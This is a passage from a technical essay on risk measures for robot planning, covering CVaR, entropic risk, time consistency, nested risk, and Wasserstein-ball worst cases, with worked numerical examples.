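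| Plan | CVaR if the job is certain | CVaR if the customer cancels half the time |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of 1 whenever the job goes ahead | 1 | 1 |
| A 20% chance of a loss of 3 when the job goes ahead | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A robot that minimises CVaR accepts the sure loss if the job is certain, but chooses the gamble if there is a 50% chance that the customer will cancel at no cost. The cancellation affects both plans equally, so under the independence axiom it should not change the robot's choice.

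The reversal happens because the cancelled jobs fill half of the distribution with zeros. For the sure loss, the worst half is still all losses of 1. For the gamble, the loss of 3 used to take up two fifths of the tail and now takes up one fifth. Once the customer confirms the job, CVaR favours the sure loss again. Conflicts of this kind cause trouble for planners that apply CVaR over many time steps.

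Majumdar and Pavone argue against expected utility theory by citing experiments in which people avoid bets with unknown probabilities in ways the theory cannot explain. These experiments don't settle how a robot should choose. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 argument, which Föllmer and Weber set out, is more fundamental because it challenges the theory's independence axiom. Suppose nobody knows the probabilities of two scenarios, and a bet on either seems equally good. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets gives a known 50% chance of winning whichever scenario occurs. It seems reasonable to prefer the toss, but independence rules this out. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures with a lottery whose odds are the same in every scenario. Their weaker axioms lead to worst-case expectations over a set of distributions, the same form as the coherent measures.

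That argument supports CVaR as a response to unknown probabilities, but it does not justify the reversal in the table. The chance of cancellation is known, so a Gilboa–Schmeidler agent would average over it first and get 0.5 for the sure loss and 0.6 for the gamble, the same order as before. The reversal appears when a planner pools known and unknown probabilities into one set of forecasts and takes the CVaR of the whole set.

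Yaari's dual theory of choice (1987) defends CVaR more directly. It drops the independence axiom, even when the probabilities are known, and replaces it with a similar condition on payoffs. An agent that follows the theory values money linearly and is cautious by giving more weight to bad outcomes, as a mixture of CVaRs does. The theory is consistent, but it makes what counts as "rational" depend on which axiom one is willing to give up.

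### The dispute in finance

Finance, where the axioms came from, has not settled on a risk measure either. According to Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures*, the Basel rules for banks use both VaR and CVaR. For insurers, the European Solvency II rules use VaR and the Swiss Solvency Test uses CVaR.

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, collect objections to requiring subadditivity. Danielsson and colleagues found that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, so its violations of the axiom may rarely matter. Ibragimov and Walden showed that diversification can increase the risk of a large loss when tails are very heavy, and an axiom that favours diversification would then be unnatural. Heyde and colleagues would require subadditivity only for risks that rise and fall together.

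The evidence from financial portfolios may be a poor guide to robots, because VaR fails subadditivity when losses are rare, discrete events such as crashes, as with the two robots that each have a 4% crash risk. If tails are so heavy that the expected loss is infinite, the CVaR of each risk and of their sum is also infinite, so subadditivity holds trivially.

Another objection is that CVaR is not elicitable, which Gneiting proved in 2011. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) outlines the proof. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, call a statistic elicitable if some scoring rule gives the correct forecast, and only that forecast, the best expected score. The mean, for example, is elicitable because it minimises the expected squared error. Elicitability matters to an engineer who wants to compare two predictors by their average scores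 on recorded data.

Suppose one plan always brings the robot exactly to the point of contact, so its loss is zero. Another plan causes a 0.10 m overlap a quarter of the time and leaves 0.10 m of clearance otherwise. At α = 0.5, both plans have a CVaR of zero. If a scoring rule for CVaR existed, a forecast of zero would get the best expected score under each plan. It would also get the best expected score if a fair coin decided between the plans, because that score is the average of the other two. But the loss under the coin toss has a CVaR of 0.025 m, so no such rule can exist. A robot that chooses at random between two plans that each meet its CVaR limit can also exceed that limit.

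VaR is elicitable when the quantile is unique, but CVaR alone is not. A scoring rule rewards the forecast that minimises the expected score, and in the minimisation formula VaR is the minimising threshold z, while CVaR is the minimum value. This difference suggests forecasting the two together. Fissler and Ziegel proved that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions, and that a mixture of finitely many CVaRs is elicitable together with the right quantiles. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) uses the result to test which of two forecasters does better. A robot's predictor can therefore report both numbers and be scored on the pair. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* also supports forecasting in two steps, first VaR and then the average loss beyond it.

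Expectiles are the only risk measures that are elicitable, coherent and law-invariant. An expectile is the value at which the expected excess above it, multiplied by a chosen factor, equals the expected deficit below it. Expectiles other than the mean violate comonotone additivity, so Majumdar and Pavone's six axioms exclude them. Giving up elicitability seems a small loss for a planner, because it helps with comparing predictors but has little bearing on which manoeuvre is safe.

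Statistical robustness is a more practical worry. Cont and colleagues argue that the choice of a risk measure cannot be separated from the way it is estimated. They took 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's portfolio, with a VaR of $8.887 million and a CVaR of $9.291 million at α = 0.99, and added one more observation. The VaR barely changed, however large the new loss, while the CVaR rose in proportion to it. An added loss of $20 million increased the CVaR by about 12%. They also proved that subadditivity and robustness conflict for every mixture of CVaRs, because none has a robust estimator based directly on the data if arbitrarily small perturbations of the loss distribution are allowed.

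With 200 recorded encounters, the tail at α = 0.95 contains ten. One faulty sensor reading of a 3 m overlap would raise the estimated CVaR by about 0.3 m, enough to make many safe manoeuvres look unacceptable. Switching to VaR does not guarantee protection against such errors. Cont and colleagues found that if an analyst first fits a Gaussian to the data, both measures respond to the square of an outlier, which makes them more sensitive to it than the direct CVaR estimate is.

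Defenders of CVaR reply that it should be sensitive to extreme losses. An outlier in a robot's data may be a sensor fault or the only real collision on record, and a statistic that is insensitive to one will be insensitive to the other. Föllmer and Weber add that whether CVaR counts as robust depends on how one measures changes in a distribution. Cont and colleagues use a distance under which adding a tiny probability of an enormous loss counts as a small change. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle use distances that are sensitive to the tail, such as the Wasserstein distance, and CVaR then reaches the highest value on their index of robustness.

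The most important reply for planning is *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2018), which studies the use of risk measures to choose decisions. It finds that in many simple problems VaR generally leads to choices that are not robust, while CVaR generally leads to robust ones. The plan with the possible loss of 10¹⁰ illustrates the danger of using VaR. Its VaR is 1.99 as long as the catastrophe has a probability of at most 30%, but 10¹⁰ at 31%. Minimising VaR alone therefore does not penalise a plan for having a probability of catastrophe at or just below 30%.

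### Entropic risk and convex measures

Entropic risk offers a way to keep independence. It is the risk-averse form of the exponential-utility criterion that control engineers used long before CVaR:

ρ(L) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)]

The parameter γ > 0 sets the degree of caution. The measure approaches the expected loss as γ approaches zero and the worst-case loss as γ grows. In the cancellation example with γ = 1, the sure loss has a risk of 1 and the gamble has a risk of 1.57. With a 50% chance of cancellation, these values fall to 0.62 and 1.07, so the gamble still has the higher risk.

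Föllmer and Weber cite a classical result of de Finetti on risk measures that satisfy monotonicity and translation invariance. If such a measure also ranks costs by the expected value of some continuous, strictly increasing utility, it must be entropic risk or its limit, the expected loss. Only the expected loss is coherent, so a robot that ranks costs this way can use a coherent risk measure only if it considers the average loss and ignores risk.

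Entropic risk fails positive homogeneity, subadditivity and comonotone additivity, but the case for requiring positive homogeneity is weaker than it looks. Majumdar and Pavone defend the axiom as a change of units, but entropic risk also scales correctly from dollars to cents if the engineer divides γ by 100. The axiom also covers costs that really are 100 times as large, where it is questionable because an owner who can afford to replace one wrecked robot may go bankrupt after 100 wrecks. Föllmer and Weber raise the same objection in finance, because under a coherent measure an acceptable position stays acceptable however many times an investor multiplies it.

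Convex risk measures drop positive homogeneity and keep the benefit of diversification in a weaker form. With γ = 1, two robots that each have an independent 20% chance of a loss of 3 have a joint entropic risk of 3.14, equal to the sum of their separate risks. If they always fail together, the joint risk is 4.40. An agency using this measure would charge extra for failures with a common cause, such as a software fault across a fleet. Under CVaR it could not, because comonotone additivity limits the joint deposit to the sum of the separate ones.

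Convex measures also treat doubts about the model more gradually. Their general form is

ρ(L) = the largest value of E_p[L] − penalty(p) over all distributions p

For a coherent measure, the penalty is either zero or infinite, so a distribution counts fully or not at all, which Rockafellar calls "rather black and white". CVaR's penalty is zero as long as no outcome's probability exceeds 1/(1−α) times its estimated value, and infinite otherwise. For entropic risk, the penalty rises smoothly as p departs from the estimated distribution, and equals 1/γ times the relative entropy between the two. *Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications* (Centrone, Hitaj and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the axioms further, building robust measures that need not satisfy translation invariance or full convexity.

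The smooth penalty has a drawback when losses can be extreme. For the plan with a 20% chance of losing 10¹⁰, entropic risk with γ = 1 is less than 2 below 10¹⁰, so the 80% chance of a small loss barely affects it. Entropic risk is infinite at every γ for any loss whose tail falls more slowly than an exponential, including the heavy-tailed loss from the estimation table, whose CVaR is finite. A planner that minimises entropic risk then could not distinguish a slightly dangerous plan from a very dangerous one, since both would have infinite risk.

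## Limiting risk over many time steps

The examples so far cover a single manoeuvre, but a robot that replans 50 times a second makes 180,000 decisions an hour. A planner can apply CVaR to a long run in three ways, and a plan that is acceptable under one can be unacceptable under another. It can limit the CVaR of the loss at each step, as Samuelson and Yang do. It can limit the CVaR of one loss for the whole run, such as the total cost or the worst violation. Or it can nest the measure by taking the CVaR at the last step, then the CVaR of that result one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

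### From one step to a whole mission

A CVaR limit of zero at α = 0.95 caps the probability of a violation at 5% per step. If the steps are independent and each has a 5% probability of violation, the chance of at least one violation in 20 steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is also the maximum for dependent steps if the 5% cap holds at every step regardless of what happened in earlier steps.

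If the caps hold only for probabilities calculated at the start of the run, the planner has to use the union bound, under which the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step. With a 5% cap at each of 20 steps, that sum is 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Using the union bound to keep the probability of any violation within 5% over 20 steps requires a cap of 0.25% per step, or α = 0.9975.

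Longer missions need far smaller per-step risk limits. At 50 steps a second, a million hours contain 1.8 × 10¹¹ steps, so a target of one failure in that time allows a risk of about 5.6 × 10⁻¹² per step. The bound is loose because violations come in clusters. If every collision lasted a second, it would show up in 50 consecutive steps, and the limit for each step could be 50 times higher. A robot in open space also takes almost none of the risk it is allowed. Even so, a planner that estimates such a small tail directly from data would need about 180 billion samples to expect one to fall in the tail. At the confidence levels that planners use, a per-step limit makes the robot more cautious but guarantees very little about the safety of a whole mission.

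Machinery standards include failure rates of one in a million hours. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

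One failure in a million hours is the boundary between performance levels c and d. These rates measure failures of safety functions, such as an emergency stop that would not cut the power when pressed, rather than collisions. A broken emergency stop hurts nobody until someone needs it, and a robot with no broken parts can still hit a pedestrian because its forecast was wrong. The table gives a sense of scale, but a planner's collision rate cannot be used to assign it a performance level.

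### Time consistency

In the cancellation example from the previous section, a controller that minimises CVaR and replans at every step would start with the gamble and switch to the sure loss if the customer confirmed, even though its model included that possibility from the start.

A time-consistent risk measure rules out such reversals. Suppose two plans have the same costs up to some step, and from then on the first is no riskier than the second in every state the robot could reach. Time consistency requires the first plan to be no riskier at every earlier step too.

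Majumdar and Pavone use a small tree, adapted from Artzner and colleagues, to show how CVaR violates this. The numbers in the tree can be read as clearances in centimetres, with negative values for an overlap. The obstacle first swerves left or right with equal probability, and then one of three equally likely clearances follows. The confidence level is α = 1/3, so the tail is the worst two thirds of the outcomes.

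| When the planner judges the plan | Possible clearances (cm) | Clearances in the tail (cm) | CVaR of the loss (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a swerve to the left | −10, 12, 14 | −10, 12 | −1 |
| After a swerve to the right | −20, 22, 22 | −20, 22 | −1 |
| At the start | all six | −20, −10, 12, 14 | +1 |

With a limit of zero, the planner rejects the plan at the start, although it is certain to accept the same plan one step later. The decision changes because the tail at the start contains all three outcomes on the left branch but only the worst outcome on the right. The initial risk calculation in effect uses the left branch's average and the right branch's worst case. After the swerve, the calculation uses the worst two thirds of outcomes on whichever branch the robot is on.

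With a fixed α, a plan can break the CVaR limit at the start yet meet it in every later state. The reverse cannot happen, because the CVaR at the start is never below the average of the CVaRs at the next step.

Other coherent measures can err towards accepting too much risk. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which a cost of 100 arises only if two successive moves go in different directions. The probability of an upward move is either 0.4 or 0.6 at both steps, but which is unknown. The worst-case expected cost is 48 at the start and 60 after the first move, whichever way that move went. With a limit of 50, a robot would therefore start a plan whose worst-case expected cost is certain to exceed the limit one step later.

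A planner may not need full time consistency. Roorda and Schumacher (2005), in *Time Consistency Conditions for Acceptability Measures*, define a weaker condition called sequential consistency. It requires that a plan acceptable at the start stay acceptable along at least one path, and that a plan unacceptable at the start stay unacceptable along at least one path. CVaR meets the first requirement but fails the second, as the tree shows.

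### Nested risk and its price

The standard way to get time consistency is to nest a one-step risk measure ρ:

risk of the run = L₀ + ρ(L₁ + ρ(L₂ + … + ρ(L_T)))

L₀ to L_T are the losses at each step, and each ρ uses the information available when the robot reaches that step. The calculation runs backwards from the last step. In the tree, the CVaR is −1 cm after either swerve, and the CVaR of a guaranteed loss of −1 cm is also −1 cm, so the plan now passes at the start too. Chow and Pavone cite Ruszczyński's 2010 theorem that nesting coherent one-step measures always gives time consistency. Under weak assumptions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form.

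Nesting also suits dynamic programming, because the planner only has to replace the expected value with ρ in the usual backward calculation. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) develops the theory for costs with no upper bound. Chow and Pavone apply nesting to MPC for linear systems whose coefficients vary at random among a finite list of values. They prove that their controller stabilises the system, and compute its actions by convex optimisation, fast enough for real-time use over moderate horizons.

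The drawback is extra caution when losses add up. Suppose each of 20 steps has an independent 5% chance of a scrape that costs $100, and α = 0.95.

| Measure of the run's cost | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected total | $100 |
| CVaR of the total | $338 |
| CVaR nested over two blocks of ten steps | $450 |
| CVaR nested over all 20 steps | $2,000 |

The last figure is the cost of a scrape at every single step, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶.

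CVaR equals the worst expected value an adversary can produce by reweighting probabilities within a limit, and Chow and colleagues use this to explain how CVaR of the total differs from nested CVaR. When CVaR is applied to the total at α = 0.95, the adversary can make any complete path up to 20 times as likely. It can use the whole factor at one step or split it, for example into two factors of about 4.5, but it cannot make the worst outcome happen at every step. Nesting gives the adversary a new factor of 20 at each step, and Chow and colleagues call the result "very conservative".

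This does not hold for every loss, though. The plan in the tree passes under nested CVaR but fails under the CVaR of the whole run. Nesting can also be more lenient when the loss only records whether a collision happens. Suppose the loss is 1 if the robot collides at any time and 0 otherwise, with a 0.1% chance of collision at each of 20 steps. At α = 0.95, the nested CVaR is 0.33, while the CVaR of the whole run is 0.40.

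Nested values are also hard to interpret, as Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge even though they recommend nesting. The $338 is the average cost of the worst 5% of runs, but the $450 and the $2,000 have no such meaning, and they differ only because the engineer divided the run into steps differently. A faster control loop could therefore raise a robot's nested risk even if its behaviour stayed the same.

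Roorda and Schumacher (2008), in *How to apply Tail Value at Risk over multiple time steps*, propose a compromise that satisfies sequential consistency without this accumulation of caution. The choice of one-step measure is also open. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2017) suggests deriving it from confidence regions for the disturbance model, which would make the robot's caution depend on the quality of its data, but leaves this to future work.

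### Why CVaR cannot have both properties

Majumdar and Pavone ask whether the conflict between time consistency and ease of interpretation is avoidable. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) had already proved a theorem, in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, which suggests that it mostly isn't. The theorem covers risk measures that satisfy monotonicity and translation invariance, give zero risk to a zero loss, and give positive risk to any possible loss that has no offsetting gain. If such a measure is also law-invariant and time-consistent, it must be entropic risk or one of its limits, the expected loss and the worst case. The theorem assumes bounded losses and a new continuous random draw at every step.

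Only the two limits, the average and the worst case, are coherent. Any coherent measure between them, such as CVaR, therefore lacks either law invariance or time consistency. Taking the CVaR of the whole run preserves law invariance, while nested CVaR preserves time consistency but depends on when information arrives. For the six clearances in the tree, nested CVaR is −1 cm if the robot learns the outcome in two stages and +1 cm if it learns everything at once.

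Law invariance is one of Majumdar and Pavone's six axioms. Nested CVaR satisfies it for each one-step assessment but not for the whole run, which is awkward for their position because their certification agency would be insuring the run.

Entropic risk avoids the conflict, and a planner can minimise it by dynamic programming without adding anything to the state. However, its parameter is hard to set. *Risk-Averse Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Chapman, 2022) reports thermostat simulations in which a more risk-averse setting sometimes increased both the mean and the variance of the cost.

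### Optimising the CVaR of a whole run

An engineer who wants to limit the CVaR of the total loss can accept the inconsistency and have the robot commit to a policy at the start, which Samuelson and Yang call precommitment. Finding the best policy is harder than usual because the standard equations of dynamic programming fail for CVaR, as *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out. These equations assume that the best action depends only on the current state, but with CVaR it can also depend on the losses so far, since they affect whether the run ends in the tail.

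Bäuerle and Ott solved this problem in 2011 by adding the running total to the state. Their method starts from the minimisation formula for CVaR, with L as the total loss:

lowest CVaR = minimum over z of { z + [minimum over policies of E[(L − z)+]]/(1−α) }

The formula swaps the order of two minimisations, which never changes the result. For a fixed threshold z, the inner problem minimises an ordinary expected value. Dynamic programming can solve this problem once the state includes the running total, and the planner then searches for the best z.

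A policy that minimises the CVaR of the total loss can behave oddly. Suppose the loss at each step is never negative. Once the running total passes the threshold z, every further unit of loss counts equally, so the robot minimises its expected remaining loss and gives no extra weight to very large losses. If the total is certain to stay below z, the robot has no reason to reduce its loss at all. Both behaviours are optimal for the CVaR as judged at the start, but few engineers would want a robot to become less careful after a bad start.

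The running total also adds computation, because it is continuous even when the robot has finitely many states. Chow and colleagues therefore proposed a different extra variable, the share of outcomes that the tail contains. In the tree, this share is 2/3 at the start. It becomes 1 after a swerve to the left, where all three outcomes are in the tail, and 1/3 after a swerve to the right. The left branch makes up three quarters of the tail, with an average loss of −5.33 cm, and the right branch makes up one quarter, with a loss of 20 cm. Their weighted average is +1 cm, which is the CVaR at the start.

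Pflug and Pichler had proved a general version of this calculation for a fixed policy. The CVaR is the largest weighted average that an adversary can get by dividing the tail among the next states. Chow and colleagues turned this result into a planning algorithm that picks the best action for each combination of state and tail share, assuming the worst division. The tail share lies between 0 and 1, so a grid can cover it, and a single computation gives policies for every confidence level. They offered a proof that the method finds the optimal policy and tested it on path planning over a grid with thousands of states.

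Other researchers adopted the method, including for motion planning in automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) later showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the optimality claim is false. Their counterexample has one decision and α = 0.5. The robot starts in one of two states with equal probability. In state A it can stop, with no loss, or take a gamble with a 40% chance of losing 50 and a 60% chance of gaining 100. In state B it always gains 10.

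If the robot stops in A, the worst half of the outcomes are all zeros, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the loss of 50, with probability 0.2, and gains of 10, with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is 14. Stopping therefore gives the lowest achievable CVaR, 0. The decomposition instead gives −4, a gain that no policy can achieve.

The error comes from the order of the choices. A real policy fixes the action in A, and the adversary then picks the worst division of the tail for that action. In the algorithm, the adversary divides the tail first and the robot responds. If the adversary puts the whole tail in A, which is the worst division for a robot that stops, the robot can switch to the gamble and expect to gain 40. The adversary does best by putting 60% of the tail in A, which gives the value of −4. At that division the two actions have equal value, so the algorithm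 may choose the gamble.

A finer grid does not fix this, since the gap exists even with a continuous tail share. Bäuerle and Ott's method is unaffected. The decomposition is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy, so an engineer who has a policy from the flawed algorithm can compute its true CVaR before using it.

### Safe sets for a whole run

For collision avoidance, the total loss is a poor summary of a run because ample clearance at one step can offset a collision at another. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the maximum loss over the run, where the loss is how far the state lies outside a safe region and is negative inside it. A risk-sensitive safe set contains every starting state from which some policy can keep the CVaR of this maximum at or below a chosen level.

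If that level is zero, the probability that the robot crosses the boundary during the run is at most 1−α. At α = 0.95, this caps the probability at 5% over all 20 steps, compared with 64% when each step has a separate limit. Measuring how far the robot strays is also useful when the boundary is uncertain.

To compute these sets, Chapman and colleagues replaced the maximum with a sum of exponentials of the violation at each step, in which the largest violation dominates. They proved that this replacement can only shrink the safe set. They then minimised the CVaR of the sum with an algorithm adapted from Chow and colleagues. They conjectured that the algorithm was correct and supported this with simulations of a stormwater system, but Hau and colleagues list the conjecture among the results that their counterexample refutes. Because the decomposition can report a lower CVaR than any policy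 can achieve, the computed set may include unsafe starting states.

Later work avoids the decomposition. *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2021) derives an upper bound on the CVaR of the maximum, so the sets are again cautious. The method adds no variable to the state, and solving one standard decision problem gives the sets for a family of confidence levels. Chapman also describes an exact method, developed with Fauss and Smith, that follows the same logic as Bäuerle and Ott's. It adds the largest loss so far to the state, solves an expected-value problem for each threshold z, and picks the best threshold.

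Chapman notes that such methods have the same scaling problems as dynamic programming. They also need a representative set of disturbance distributions or a way to generate representative samples. A small error in the disturbance model can recur at every step.

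## How the worst case over a Wasserstein ball is computed

CVaR alone guards only against errors in the probabilities of the forecast outcomes. A Wasserstein ball also lets an adversary move the outcomes, as long as the total movement stays within a limit.

### Transport plans

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, suggest picturing a probability distribution as a pile of sand. Reshaping one pile into another takes more work if there is more sand to shift or if it has to go further. A transport plan specifies how much probability goes from each outcome of a distribution P to each outcome of a distribution Q. Formally, it is a joint distribution for a pair (ξ, ξ′) in which ξ follows P and ξ′ follows Q. If d(ξ, ξ′) is the distance between two outcomes, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

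W_p(P, Q) = the minimum over transport plans of (E[d(ξ, ξ′)^p])^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the average distance moved, the version used in earlier sections. With p = 2 it is the root mean square, which gives long moves more weight. With p = ∞ it is the longest distance any of the probability moves. Here are all three, in metres, for some changes to the 20 forecasts.

| Change | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
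|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 passes 0.10 m closer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only the closest pass 0.10 m closer | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.10 |
| Only the closest pass 1 m closer | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The same radius therefore allows very different errors depending on p. If ε = 0.01 m and p = 1, the adversary can shift 5% of the probability by 0.20 m, or 1% of it by 1 m. With p = 2, it can shift 1% by only 0.10 m. With p = ∞, no outcome can move more than 0.01 m, so the robot is in effect doing classical robust control around each forecast.

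W_p never decreases as p increases, so p = 1 gives the largest ball for a given radius. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) shows a limitation of the p = 1 ball by comparing it with the p = ∞ ball, although the variety of distributions in the p = 1 ball is usually considered a strength.

### Other ambiguity sets

Before Wasserstein balls became practical, many researchers used moment sets, which contain every distribution with a given mean and covariance. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, call it "curious" to assume that the moments are known exactly and that nothing else about the distribution is known.

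Among all losses with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the largest possible CVaR is μ + σ√(α/(1−α)). At α = 0.90, this is 3σ above the mean, compared with 1.76σ for a Gaussian. The worst-case distribution has only two outcomes, one of which is 3σ above the mean and has a probability of 10%. More data would improve the estimates of μ and σ but would never rule out this distribution, so the margin stays at 3σ. A Wasserstein ball, by contrast, can shrink towards the true distribution as samples accumulate, which is why Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, prefer it for robots in cluttered spaces.

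The other common choice is a ball based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the relative entropy from the discussion of entropic risk. KL divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome and ignores how close different outcomes are. If the forecast gives an outcome zero probability, so does every distribution in the ball. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore conclude that if the true distribution is continuous and the ball is centred on samples, the ball contains the true distribution with probability zero, whatever its radius.

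Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the problem with a photograph from a device that loses some contrast, so that black pixels come out a little too light and white ones a little too dark. By KL divergence, the true image's histogram is further from the observed one (5.05) than the histogram of a picture too dark to show much detail (2.33). Any KL ball around the observed histogram that contains the true one therefore also contains the dark picture's. By Wasserstein distance, the true histogram is closer, at 30.7 grey levels compared with 84.0 for the dark picture's.

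The objection is weaker if the forecast is continuous. Suppose a predictor outputs a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the truth is the same Gaussian shifted by δ. The KL divergence is then δ²/(2σ²), which is finite but depends on the size of the shift relative to σ. For a shift of 0.10 m, the KL divergence is 0.5 if σ is 0.10 m and 50 if σ is 0.01 m, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.10 m in both cases. An overconfident predictor therefore needs a far larger KL ball to cover the same error.

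Some divergences allow new outcomes but don't account for how extreme they are. With total variation distance and a radius of 0.10, an adversary can put 10% of the probability on a head-on crash, even if the obstacle was far away in every forecast. The worst-case CVaR at α = 0.90 is then the worst loss that is physically possible.

### From infinitely many distributions to one price

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so a planner cannot check them one by one. A duality theorem gets around this. For a loss ℓ and a nominal distribution made of N samples ξ₁, …, ξ_N,

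the largest E_Q[ℓ] over Q in the ball = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λε^p + (1/N) Σᵢ max over ξ of [ℓ(ξ) − λ d(ξ, ξᵢ)^p]

The number λ is a penalty on moving probability, and it replaces the fixed budget. The budget links the samples, because moving one leaves less for the others. With the penalty, the adversary can treat each sample separately and move it to the point where the increase in loss exceeds the penalty by the most. The search over distributions becomes a search over λ and N destinations, one for each sample.

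One half of the theorem has a short proof. Take any Q in the ball and the transport plan that leads to it. The plan's average cost E[d^p] is at most ε^p, so for any λ ≥ 0

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_Q[ℓ] + λ(ε^p − E[d^p]) = λε^p + E[ℓ(ξ) − λ d(ξ, ξᵢ)^p]

and no sample can contribute more to the last term than it would at its best destination. The right-hand side of the theorem is therefore never too low, which is the half that safety depends on.

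The other half, that the bound with the best multiplier equals the worst case, is harder to prove. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved it for p = 1 and samples in a convex set. Gao and Kleywegt extended it to every finite p ≥ 1 and any nominal distribution, including a Gaussian, by constructing distributions that approach the worst case. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) allows transport costs that need not be distances. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) stated a version with several transport budgets at once.

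Gao and Kleywegt also show that if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most N + 1 outcomes, in which at most one sample splits in two and each of the others moves as a whole. Sometimes there is none, for example when p = 1, the only sample is at zero, and the loss is the amount by which ξ exceeds 1. The adversary can then push the expected loss as close to ε as it likes by moving less and less probability to larger and larger values of ξ, but no distribution in the ball reaches ε.

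The difficulty of the remaining calculation depends on the loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that for p = 1 the calculation becomes a finite convex program if ℓ is the maximum of finitely many concave functions and the set of possible outcomes is closed and convex. It becomes a linear program if those functions are affine, the set is a polytope and d is based on the 1-norm or the ∞-norm. If the loss does not have this form, a version of the program still gives an upper bound on the worst case.

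Collision avoidance meets these conditions when the shapes are convex and don't rotate, because the loss ℓ, the negative of the clearance, is then a concave function of the obstacle's position. Computing CVaR requires the worst case of (ℓ − z)+, the larger of ℓ − z and zero, which is a maximum of two concave functions. A robot can therefore compute the worst-case CVaR of a fixed plan by convex optimisation. Choosing the plan is still hard, because the loss is also concave in the robot's own position.

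### A bound that needs no optimisation

Even an easy convex program is too slow for some planners. In one simulation, the controller in *DR²-MPPI* (Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,200 candidate trajectories of 20 steps each at every update. Calculating the worst-case CVaR exactly would mean solving 24,000 optimisation problems per obstacle at each update, so the controller uses a bound instead.

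The bound applies if the loss has a Lipschitz constant K, which means that |ℓ(ξ) − ℓ(ξ′)| ≤ K d(ξ, ξ′) for all outcomes. For clearance K is 1, because an obstacle that shifts by a centimetre changes the clearance by at most a centimetre. Then

worst-case CVaR ≤ nominal CVaR + Kε/(1−α)^(1/p)

To derive it, take any Q in the ball and the transport plan from the nominal outcomes ξ to the new outcomes ξ′. The CVaR under Q is E[w ℓ(ξ′)] for some weights w that average 1 and never exceed 1/(1−α). The same weights give E[w ℓ(ξ)] on the nominal outcomes, which is at most the nominal CVaR. The CVaR therefore rises by at most

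E[w (ℓ(ξ′) − ℓ(ξ))] ≤ K E[w d]

The weights average 1, so E[w d] is a weighted average of the distances moved and is at most (E[w d^p])^(1/p). Because w is at most 1/(1−α), this bound is at most ε/(1−α)^(1/p).

The factor of 1/(1−α) appears because the adversary can use the whole radius ε on the tail. In the running example with α = 0.90, p = 1 and ε = 0.01 m, the correction is 0.01/0.10 = 0.10 m, which raises the CVaR from −0.10 m to zero. The adversary can achieve this by moving each of the two closest passes 0.10 m closer, which uses a Wasserstein distance of 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01 m. Moving all 20 passes 0.10 m closer gives the same CVaR, because the other 18 are outside the tail, but uses ten times the distance.

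The correction depends strongly on α and p. The table gives it in metres for K = 1 and ε = 0.01 m.

| α | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With p = 1, raising α from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the correction by ten, although an engineer may think of it as a modest increase in caution. The same radius defines a different ball for each p, so the table does not show that a larger p is less cautious in practice. As Beklaryan and colleagues point out, a fair comparison needs a separately calibrated radius for each p.

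### The worst-case probability of a collision

The bound does not cover yes-or-no losses, because a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at contact has no Lipschitz constant. The worst-case probability of a collision is even easier to compute, though. The adversary moves probability into contact, starting with the samples closest to contact, until the budget runs out. With p = 1, moving the closest pass uses 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 m, and moving the next takes 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 m. These two samples, each with probability 0.05, use up the budget of 0.01 m, so the worst-case probability is 10%.

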